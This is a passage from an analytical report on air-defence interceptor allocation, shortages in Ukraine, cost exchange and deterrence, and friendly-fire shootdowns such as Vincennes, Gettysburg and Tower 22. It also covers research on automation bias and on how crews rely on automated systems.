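| 300 | 229.7 | 220 | 220 | 16 |

Spreading the shots evenly helps as much as doubling the stock of interceptors when there are 100 targets, but only as much as adding 16 interceptors when there are 300. A hundred interceptors can kill at most 80 targets on average, so an average of 70 out of 150 get through even with perfect allocation and shoot-look-shoot.

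Against 150 targets, going from random fire to perfect allocation stops 18 more. Giving a well-coordinated defence another 50 interceptors stops 40 more.

Better allocation can still reduce losses substantially when interceptors are short, if some targets matter much more than others. Suppose 50 of the 150 targets would each cause a loss of 10, and the other 100 would each cause a loss of 1. A defence that can't tell them apart fires at any 100 of them and suffers an average loss of 280. One that can tell them apart fires two interceptors at each of the 50 more dangerous targets and ignores the rest. It lets 102 targets through on average instead of 70, but the average loss falls to 120.

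A battle manager with too few interceptors gains more from good threat evaluation than from avoiding duplicate shots, but only if threats are labelled correctly. The gain is small when every incoming missile is dangerous, because there is little reason to prioritise one over another.

### Ukraine's missing interceptors

Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles is close to the case in the bottom row of that table. In the model, any interceptor can hit any target, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ihnat as saying that only Patriot can reliably shoot down ballistic missiles. Even a full stock of interceptor drones therefore doesn't help against them.

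Comparing two nights helps distinguish a shortage of interceptors from poor battle management. On 14 May, Ukraine stopped 29 of 35 cruise missiles (83%) and 12 of 18 ballistic missiles (67%), according to the Air Force figures Massa cites. On 20 November, it stopped 94% of cruise missiles but only 11% of ballistic missiles. If tracking or coordination had broken down across the country, the interception rate for cruise missiles should have fallen too.

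Better Russian missiles could partly explain the collapse in Ukraine's interception rate. Russia had already upgraded the Iskander-M, its main ballistic missile, by May 2025, when Ukraine reportedly shot down six out of nine in one night (OSW, 2025). A year later the rate was about the same, so that upgrade can't explain the collapse that followed, although a newer one might.

The supply figures are more consistent with a shortage. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October that Ukraine had to stop about 150 ballistic missiles a month but received only about 150 Patriot interceptors a year from the United States, or about 12 a month (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). At a kill probability of 0.8, 12 interceptors would stop at most 9.6 missiles on average. Ukraine stopped 11 ballistic missiles in October, which Axe (2026), in *How can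 Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, puts at 7% of those launched.

Even those twelve may not have arrived. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 interceptors, including the shipments due each month from September to December. The newspaper's sources said that nearly every ballistic missile reached its target because launchers were empty. From September to November, Ukraine stopped 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. The research group Frontline Data Lab estimated the total because the Air Force hasn't published the number launched.

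By the model's estimate, better allocation could have added few kills on 20 November. With a kill probability of 0.8, killing three missiles takes about four interceptors. Four interceptors would kill 3.06 missiles on average if fired at random at 27 missiles, and 3.2 if perfectly coordinated. Choosing which missiles to shoot at could still have mattered, for example to protect a power station before a bridge.

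Cruise missiles may be becoming a problem too. Ukraine stopped only 64% of them on 1 December, but one night is too little to establish a trend. It is also unclear from the counts alone whether the crews lacked interceptors, saw the missiles late or had to stop them on a route that was harder to defend.

### Which failures could coordination have prevented?

The clearest reports of poor coordination come from the defence of Israel in April 2024, when the US services fought largely separately despite a central plan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that this raised the risk of friendly fire and produced worse solutions than a joint defence would have. Neither the institute nor Isler estimates how many interceptors the services wasted.

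A count of wasted interceptors would be hard to interpret. In the model with 60 targets, random fire sends about 45 of the 100 interceptors at targets that another shot has already killed or will kill. The even spread still sends 32 at such targets, because most of its second shots turn out to be unnecessary, though nobody could have known which ones beforehand. Better coordination would therefore save only 13 of the 45. To save the rest, the defence would have to check which targets had survived each salvo before firing the next.

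Some waste comes from fixed rules. A small US and partner garrison at Al Tanf in Syria used the Coyote, a ground-launched interceptor with two missiles per launcher. Because of the missile's kill probability, the operator had to fire both at one target, and reloading took about 45 minutes. As in the earlier Patriot example, firing one missile at each of two drones would destroy more drones on average than firing both at one, but either way the launcher would be empty if a third drone arrived before it was reloaded.

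The US fighters over Iraq, Syria and Jordan in April 2024 also ran out of missiles. Eight F-15s carried eight missiles each and four F-16s carried six each, a total of 88, and they used them all within 20 minutes. The Institute counts more than 200 drones, so even if every missile had killed a different drone, more than half would still have been flying. The defence succeeded because other jets were waiting to take over, and because the drones were so slow that pilots could let some pass, turn round and catch up with them.

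Late detection causes failures even when interceptors are plentiful and no shots are duplicated, because an optimiser can't assign an interceptor to a drone that hasn't been detected. The drones attacking Al Tanf dropped below 100 feet as they approached, which kept them under the radar horizon until they were close. When 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO fighters reportedly shot down three. The Institute suggests that the older radars on Poland's F-16s may partly explain why so few were shot down, along with strict engagement rules and the towns below.

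Damaged radars have the same effect. Isler writes that fixed sensor sites proved vulnerable in the 2026 war, and the damage at the 15 US sites included air defence equipment. In the model, if losing a radar hides 20 of the 60 targets, about 21 get through, even if the defence still has 100 interceptors and spreads them evenly over the other 40. With the radar working, 5.6 would get through.

These reports contain far better evidence of empty magazines and missed detections than of duplicate shots. That may be partly because an empty launcher is easy to notice. Identifying a duplicate shot requires a record of every launch and the track it targeted, and armed forces rarely publish such records.

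### What an interceptor costs, and what it is worth

Cost exchange compares what the defender spends on stopping a weapon with what the attacker spent on it, and the ratio often looks terrible for the defender. In October 2026 the US State Department approved the sale to Ukraine of 500 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the newest type that Patriot fires, for about $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each, according to h.ua's *Росія у жовтні застосувала понад 9 тисяч БПЛА та понад 230 ракет* (2026). Firing one at a $50,000 drone (an assumed price) would cost the defender about 84 times what the attacker spent.

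But the benefit of shooting down a drone is the damage avoided, and Isler acknowledges that the value of the defended site matters too. If a drone has a 50% chance of hitting a substation and a hit would do $20 million of damage, an interceptor with a kill probability of 0.8 saves $8 million on average. By that measure the shot is worth taking, and more so if people are nearby.

The price can also understate an interceptor's value. Deliveries from the October sale will not begin before 2030, so Ukraine can't replace an interceptor this winter by paying another $4.2 million. Firing one now means giving up the best use it would otherwise have had. If a ballistic missile that could do $100 million of damage is sure to come next week, with the same 50% chance of hitting, the interceptor would save $40 million then. Using it now to save $8 million would be a mistake, even though that is more than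 its price.

An interceptor's purchase price is therefore a poor guide to its later value. An optimiser that valued interceptors at that price would fire too many when stocks were low and too few when magazines were full.

Cheap weapons ease the shortage of interceptors, but guiding them can take time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a laser-guided rocket that costs about as much as the drone it destroys. A fighter can carry 42 of them as well as eight ordinary missiles. The pilot has to hold a laser on each drone in turn, so at an assumed 15 seconds per drone, firing all 42 takes more than ten minutes. The jet runs out of ammunition less quickly, but the pilot's time now limits how fast it can destroy drones. Software that divided the drones among several jets could help a lot here, because there would be enough rockets to make a good plan worthwhile.

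The Institute also argues that a narrow focus on cost exchange leaves out the work of finding and identifying the drones. A cheap rocket is not good value if the air force needs a much more expensive radar to use it. Many European fighters still lack such radars.

### How attackers respond

Attackers can also choose weapons that exploit the defence's scarcest interceptors. According to Kullab's *Ukraine war latest*, Russia had increased its ballistic attacks on Kyiv by August 2026 to exploit the shortage of Patriot interceptors. Ihnat said Russia could launch 300 ballistic missiles a month, about twice the October figure, according to NV's *Russia capable of launching 300 ballistic missiles at Ukraine monthly* (2026).

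Larger attacks move the defence down the rows of the model's table, and timing can make this worse. On 20 November Russia launched several groups of missiles 20 to 30 minutes apart. Fenbert (2026), in *3 Kyiv bridges struck in massive Russian aerial assault on Ukraine*, quotes Zelensky as saying the aim was to complicate firefighting and clearing debris. The gaps also give a defence time to reload, but the battle manager doesn't know how much of the attack is still to come.

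Suppose the 150 targets in the model arrive in three groups of 50. A defence that mistakes the first group for the whole attack and fires two interceptors at each target stops almost all of that group but uses up its interceptors, so 102 targets get through in total. If it had known about the other groups and fired one interceptor at each target until it ran out, 70 would have got through. Better intelligence about the size of the attack would help more here than a better optimiser.

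Mixing weapon types also uses up interceptors. OSW reported in 2025 that about 40% of Russia's drones were decoys, and that others had begun flying too high for small-arms fire to be very effective. Ukraine therefore had to use missiles against them more often. If 60 armed drones and 40 decoys attack a defence that has 100 interceptors and can't tell them apart, it fires one interceptor at each, and 12 armed drones get through. If it could identify the decoys, only 5.6 armed drones would get through.

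Jet drones give defenders less time to respond and outrun some interceptor drones. On 7 November, when four-fifths of the drones were jets, Ukraine stopped 149 out of 172, or 87%, according to figures in The New Voice of Ukraine, compared with 97% of all drones on 14 May. Some of the missiles on 20 November carried cluster warheads, which scatter dozens of bomblets, according to The New Indian Express' *Russia bombards Ukraine, killing at least eight* (2026). An interceptor has to reach such a missile before the warhead opens.

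An attacker may also change direction. In April 2024 US planners correctly guessed that Iran would send drones over Iraq and the area where Syria, Iraq and Jordan meet, and placed fighters along those routes. By the end of the attack, drones were also coming through Saudi Arabia and from the Mediterranean. A plan that fits the expected routes too closely leaves little in reserve for other routes.

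The attacker can also attack the defence itself. Radars, command posts and air bases are worth more to the defence than their price suggests, because so many interceptors depend on them. In June 2026, after the April ceasefire, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two of Israel's most important air bases, according to The Defence Blog's *Russia launches record air attack on Ukraine*. Isler wants sensors and launchers that can move and work apart from each other, so that one hit doesn't disable a whole battery. A networked defence needs this more than a traditional one, because a command post that improves every battery's decisions is also a very attractive target.

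Defenders who are short of interceptors can attack the launchers. In the model with 150 targets, doubling the interceptors to 200 cuts the number of targets that get through from 70 to 22. Halving the attack to 75 targets instead cuts it to 11. Isler argues that US and Israeli strikes reduced Iran's attacks in this way in 2026. Iran's launch rate fell, and the defenders could use cheaper weapons against what remained. It is hard to know how much of the fall came from the strikes, since Iran may also have been saving missiles. Ihnat said the interceptor shortage was forcing Ukraine to consider "asymmetrical" operations against targets in Russia. Attacks on launchers can widen a war, so the decision to carry them out is political as well as military.

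### Would much better defence weaken nuclear deterrence?

People have disagreed since the 1960s about whether stopping more nuclear missiles is a good thing. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on each believing that the other could still hit back after a surprise attack. Critics of missile defence worry more about a system that could stop this weakened retaliation than about one that could stop a full attack, which nobody knows how to build.

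The 100-interceptor model illustrates the worry. Country B has 1,000 warheads and country A has 100 interceptors. If B attacks first, A's defence is almost useless, stopping 80 warheads while 920 get through. If A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's warheads on the ground, B has 100 left to fire back, and A's defence stops 80 of them. Allocation matters most in this second case, because random fire would let 45 of the 100 warheads through instead of 20.

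B's leaders might then build more warheads, or plan to launch theirs at the first warning of an attack, in which case a false alarm could start a war. This reasoning led the United States and the Soviet Union to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and a later protocol limited each side to one site with 100 interceptors. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Vladimir Putin presented new Russian nuclear weapons in 2018 and described them as a response to that decision. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome deeply destabilising.

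Supporters of missile defence reply that no sane leader would start a war expecting "only" 20 warheads to land on their cities. B would also keep some warheads on submarines that A couldn't find, and decoys could push the kill probability far below 0.8. On this view, a large arsenal remains a reliable deterrent, while the shield protects against an accidental launch or a small attack from a country such as North Korea. The shield could also make war less likely, because a leader who can stop a few missiles has less reason to strike first in a crisis. Supporters can also point out that both superpowers added thousands of warheads after signing the treaty, so limits on defence don't by themselves prevent an arms race.

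In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, proposed that a new defence should be cheap enough to expand that the other side gains nothing by adding more missiles. This test amounts to a cost-exchange ratio. In the model, if B adds ten warheads to the 100 that it could fire back, A needs about 23 more interceptors to keep the number that get through at 20, assuming it has no time to check whether one shot has hit before firing the next. To pass Nitze's test, each interceptor would have to cost less than about 45% of the combined cost of a warhead and its share of the missile that carries it. Better allocation would improve the ratio a little if A had been firing wastefully, but the kill probability would still limit it.

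Most of the defences in this section matter little to the dispute. A Patriot battery, for example, protects a small area and can't shield a country from intercontinental missiles. The critics' argument is much stronger against a national shield with hundreds of long-range or orbiting interceptors. Both sides can count launchers from satellites, but they can't see how well the software assigns interceptors, so cautious planners in B would have to assume it works.

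## What goes wrong when people rely on automated defences under time pressure?

Crews usually have to assume their own systems work, because an attack leaves no time to check every reading. That assumption has contributed to several friendly-fire incidents. In one of the worst shootdowns of a civilian aircraft, however, the system was correct but the crew believed otherwise.

### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data, wrong belief

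On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at the time. Investigators could compare the crew's account with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The table uses figures from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

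| | Aegis data at launch | The ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian code only | A civilian code and a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The zone from which his equipment received replies didn't move with the airliner, so it stayed over Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. Investigators think atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far, which helped the equipment pick up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator took the code to be the airliner's and reported it as an F-14.

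The mistake about height is harder to explain. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending while his screen showed it climbing. He may have misread the screen, or read out distances that others took for heights. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously makes the evidence fit. Some of the crew's memories may also have formed later, since the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

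The crew made its decision about seven minutes after first detecting the aircraft. The captain had known of a possible threat for 3 minutes 40 seconds, and the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. He was also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The large screens he was watching couldn't show height in real time. A smaller screen in front of his air-defence adviser could, but the adviser didn't check it. He told investigators that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable, and that the data had meant nothing to him.

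The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, noted the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Gen. George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Adm. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered warnings. The investigators found no negligence, and Crowe put the main blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

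### Patriot in 2003 and Flight 752 in 2020: wrong data

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's operators believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

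Inquiries found faults on both sides, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). The Tornado's transponder had not identified it as friendly, and the battery's crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. The British board of inquiry added that the army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

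Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. A 2005 Defense Science Board review found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and recommended giving operators more control. It also stressed how many chances for error there were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so one fatal misidentification per 20,000 would have produced two shootdowns.

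On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority said the unit had moved and had not realigned its radar with north, which made its bearings wrong by about 105 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report it but could not reach his headquarters, and he fired without permission. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but criticised Iran's account as incomplete.

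### USS Gettysburg, 2024: missing data

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The Houthis in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

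The ship's identification equipment had been failing on and off. The investigation that the Navy released in December 2025, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describes out-of-date replies on the screens and replies that didn't match other tracking data. Link 16, the data link that lets ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that on the evening of the shootdown it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., a little over two hours before the cruiser fired. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

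The jets therefore appeared as "unknown". The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just taken over and did not know that the identification equipment had failed. The watch also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Other information on the ship should have shown them that the jets were friendly.

A missing reply is strong evidence that a track is hostile only if the receiver works. In the earlier example, a missing reply multiplied the odds that a track was hostile by 20. If the ship's receiver misses half of all friendly replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds by only about 2. Starting from even odds, the chance that the track is hostile is then 66%, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will put it at 95%.

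The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Seck reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The crew had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the cruiser had spent only seven with the carrier's group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) explains that a planned ten-day joint exercise was cut to two days because there weren't enough refuelling ships.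 The cruiser had no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and many of the sailors on watch didn't know when the jets would return.

Public accounts differ on whether equipment faults contributed to the mistake. The investigators listed the faults among the reasons for the mistake, and a Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem affected ships well beyond the Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent over $55 million on fixing Aegis. But The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, and the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only training, cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members speaking up. The investigators probably thought the crew could have avoided the mistake despite the faults.

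A German frigate had made a similar mistake in the same sea ten months earlier, firing two interceptors at a US MQ-9 drone and missing with both (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*).

### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026: no evidence against AI

No public evidence shows that AI caused either of the US friendly-fire losses of 2026. On 2 March, the third day of the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", a term that might refer to a missile battery.

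Later reports pointed to a fighter jet. Rogoway (2026), in The War Zone, relays a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers there the day before.

It isn't public what the Kuwaiti pilot's instruments showed or how long he had. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot said that pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder first and, if no friendly reply comes back, go close enough to look. It isn't clear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. One video seems to show the Kuwaiti jet firing from within sight of an F-15E, which would suggest that the pilot could have recognised it, but The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises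 New Questions* (2026) could not confirm that the video is real.

New Lines Magazine treated the incident as a warning about AI but offered no evidence that AI was involved. It also wrote that most people suspected a Patriot battery, although by then suspicion in the reporting had already shifted towards the fighter.

On 4 December an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary assessment, which blames "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile attacks. *"Incorrect Targeting" Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the F-16 was one of a pair. Iranian media first claimed that an Iranian missile hit it. The full investigation has only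 begun, so the public doesn't yet know what the other crew saw or believed.

Two days later, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term could make friendly fire cases harder to find in records, since it could also describe a strike on the wrong enemy building.

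### Tower 22, 2024: the opposite mistake

Crews can also fail to react to a real threat. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported the next day, citing officials, that the crew might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time. A few weeks later, other officials told The Spokesman-Review that the attacking drone had probably flown too low for radar to detect.

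The Army's investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in part, reached a different conclusion. At 5:30 a.m. the crew was watching the American drone finish its flight. A minute later the radar display signalled an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept its attention and main camera on the friendly drone. The attack drone hit at 5:35, about four minutes after the signal. Nobody had identified the object or told people to take cover.

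So the friendly drone probably distracted the crew rather than causing a mistaken identification. Some crew members remembered two objects they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter. The radar could not distinguish drones from birds, and the crew was exhausted from long night shifts. The enlisted leader in charge did not feel able to make big decisions. An intelligence warning about 90 minutes earlier had given the crew some reason to be suspicious.

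A better crew might still not have stopped the drone. Tower 22 had only electronic jamming equipment, because commanders had refused its request for a system that could shoot drones down. But four minutes' warning would have given many of the 350 people on the base time to reach shelter.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that pointed out problems. When the aid missed a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

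Wrong automated advice can mislead experts too. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who got correct advice. The doctors had minutes for each case, whereas an air defence crew may have only seconds.

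In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly wary of its advice, people who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make a crew trust it more without helping them spot its errors. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to trained operators.

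The Patriot battery's crew followed a wrong label, like the students who followed a wrong instruction. The Gettysburg's crew missed a problem that their equipment had not flagged. But automation bias doesn't explain what happened on the Vincennes, where the adviser trusted his colleagues over his screen, so teaching him to be more sceptical of machines would have made things worse.

The expectation of an attack contributed to nearly all these shootdowns. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, the Patriot crews were watching for Iraqi missiles, and Iran was waiting for American retaliation. Past mistakes also shape what people expect. In 1987 the US frigate Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Vincennes investigators listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons the captain fired.

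### Alarms that people stop believing

A crew that sees many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues varied the share of alarms that were real. About 90% of people responded at a rate close to that share, so if half the alarms were real, they responded to roughly half. This is a poor strategy when ignoring a real alarm could lead to deaths.

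Tower 22's radar could have produced many false alarms because it reported objects without classifying them. Suppose a better radar raised an alarm for 99% of attack drones and only 1% of birds. If one object in a thousand was an attack drone and the rest were birds, about 91% of the alarms would still be false.

Professionals don't always respond this way. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five US air traffic control centres. About 47% were false, but controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no slower to act on real ones and didn't miss more of them. It probably helps that controllers can often see on their own screens whether two aircraft are getting too close, whereas the crew at Tower 22 had a dot that might have been a bird.

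### Watching, approving and losing practice

People find it hard to monitor a machine that is usually right. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while an automated system watched for engine faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people noticed 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability switched between high and low, they noticed 82%. A dependable air defence system may therefore leave its crew badly prepared for when it fails.

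Doing less of a task can also weaken the skill. A 2025 study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a type of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. There is no comparable public study of air defence crews. They might lose skills faster because they rarely face real attacks, or more slowly because much of their work is training.

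When operators must repeatedly approve software recommendations that are nearly always right, approval can become routine. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that rare things are also harder to spot. People searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If operators missed wrong recommendations at the same rates, software that was wrong 10% of the time would lead to wrong shots in 1.6% of cases, and software that was wrong 1% of the time would do so in 0.3% of cases. A tenfold reduction in the software's error rate would therefore reduce wrong shots only about fivefold.

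### Would more automation have prevented these mistakes?

Supporters of automation can point out that people made most of these errors, and that software isn't affected by panic or by memories of the attack on the USS Stark. The Vincennes investigators' conclusion supports this argument. In the other cases, whether software would have done better depends largely on which data it would have received. The table omits the 2026 losses because too little information about them is public.

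| Case | What the software would have had | Likely result without a person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct height and speed, and a civilian code | Depends on the rule; many sensible rules would not have fired |
| Patriot and the Tornado | A wrong label | It would have fired, perhaps sooner |
| Flight 752 | Bearings about 105 degrees out | It would probably have fired unless it could detect the misalignment |
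| Gettysburg | Tracks without valid identification | It might have fired unless it allowed for its own faults |
| Tower 22 | A radar contact about four minutes before impact | An automatic alarm would probably have warned the base |

The made-up Aegis rule in the earlier section on systems in service engages only tracks below 500 metres and faster than 200 m/s, among other conditions. Flight 655 was at about 3,950 metres and flying at about 198 m/s, so that rule would not have engaged it, but a rule that engaged any unidentified aircraft heading for the ship without answering warnings would have. Crowe also noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and that an attacker might use a civilian code as a disguise.

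For the Gettysburg, simpler automation might have helped more than automatic firing. The Navy knew which jets had taken off, and a program could have compared the unknown tracks with a list of aircraft still to land, though it would have needed up-to-date information from the carrier, which was also scarce that night. For Flight 752, automatic alignment with north would have removed the main error without changing who made the decision.

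Investigations are also a one-sided sample, because they follow disasters. A fair comparison of operators and software would need counts of how often each stopped the other from firing at a friendly aircraft, and nobody publishes those counts.

### Displays that show what is uncertain

After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe suggested showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological tests for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A climb marker is a good remedy for the mistake it addresses, since it would have shown the captain the correct information, but it would not have helped the Gettysburg.

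The Gettysburg's crew needed to know that a missing reply meant very little. A warning light on a maintenance panel wouldn't have been much use to a watch looking at tracks. A warning next to each affected track would be better, changing "unknown" to "unknown, identification equipment faulty". It would also still be there after a change of watch, when people can forget to mention a fault.

Some evidence suggests that showing a system's confidence helps. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a computer aid that advised pilots on handling ice on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change over time had fewer stalls and were more likely to change their response when its advice was wrong. A Patriot crew that saw the label "missile" with a low confidence score might have looked again. But the software may give a wrong label a high confidence score, as it would with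 a misaligned radar.

More information can also draw attention away from what matters, as the table of changes did for busy students in the earlier frigate experiment. Designers should therefore test a new display on crews who are also tracking, identifying and firing.

### Training for the night the system fails

The US Navy has made 15 changes to its combat training since the Gettysburg shootdown, TWZ reports. That count is weak evidence that crews have improved. A more useful measure would be how many crews notice when an instructor secretly disables the identification equipment during an exercise, and how long it takes them.

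Exercises of that kind fit the 1993 finding that people watch a system more closely when its reliability varies. They would also let crews practise deciding without the equipment, which may slow the loss of skill. Deliberately weakening a live system during a war would be reckless, so it should be done only in simulators and exercises. Crews could also learn to doubt a system that is right, as the adviser on the Vincennes in effect did. In half the exercises, therefore, the machine should be right and a colleague wrong.

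Joint training matters too. The Gettysburg's crew lacked basic knowledge about the carrier's plans, and two days of exercises instead of ten left little time to find out which procedures didn't work. Rest is an easier remedy, and the Army cut Tower 22's night shift from 12 hours to eight. It also added leaders and training, so it would be hard to tell which change helped.

Crowe recommended that senior air-defence officers confirm important reports, especially ones that arrive just before the captain fires. This takes only a few seconds if the information is already on a nearby screen. The crew of the Vincennes had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which was enough time to check a screen.

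### Waiting when a track is doubtful

The British board's finding about the Tornado is a good reason to wait when a label is doubtful, but waiting leaves less time for further shots. In the earlier cruise missile example, waiting an extra 30 seconds leaves the crew two shots instead of three and raises the missile's chance of getting through from about 2% to about 7%.

Suppose waiting would reveal a friendly aircraft in four cases out of five, and shooting one down is as bad as letting a missile hit the ship. The crew should then wait if the chance that the track is friendly is more than about 6%. If it has to wait 45 seconds, only one shot remains, and the threshold rises to about 23%. If a battery can reach a ballistic missile only in the missile's last 20 seconds of flight, any real delay means the battery can't fire at all.

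The system could therefore use a slower default for tracks that are doubtful and far enough away, and keep the faster one for the rest. It might hold fire on an unidentified track for 30 seconds unless the track came within a set distance or launched something. But a fault like the one on the Gettysburg could make a doubtful track look certain. To prevent this, the software would have to classify tracks with missing or faulty identification data as doubtful, which would also delay firing on a cruise missile that gave no reply. An attacker who learned of the delay could also try to imitate a doubtful track.

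Besides firing, a crew can respond to a doubtful track by turning a camera towards it, asking a nearby ship what it sees, or telling people to take shelter. At Tower 22, a mistaken order to take cover would have disturbed the sleep of 350 people, so the crew needed far less certainty to give it than a battery needs to fire a missile. People would soon ignore the order if the base gave it for every bird, but an unknown object heading for the base 90 minutes after an intelligence warning was a good enough reason to give it.

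## Who should decide to fire when there are only seconds?

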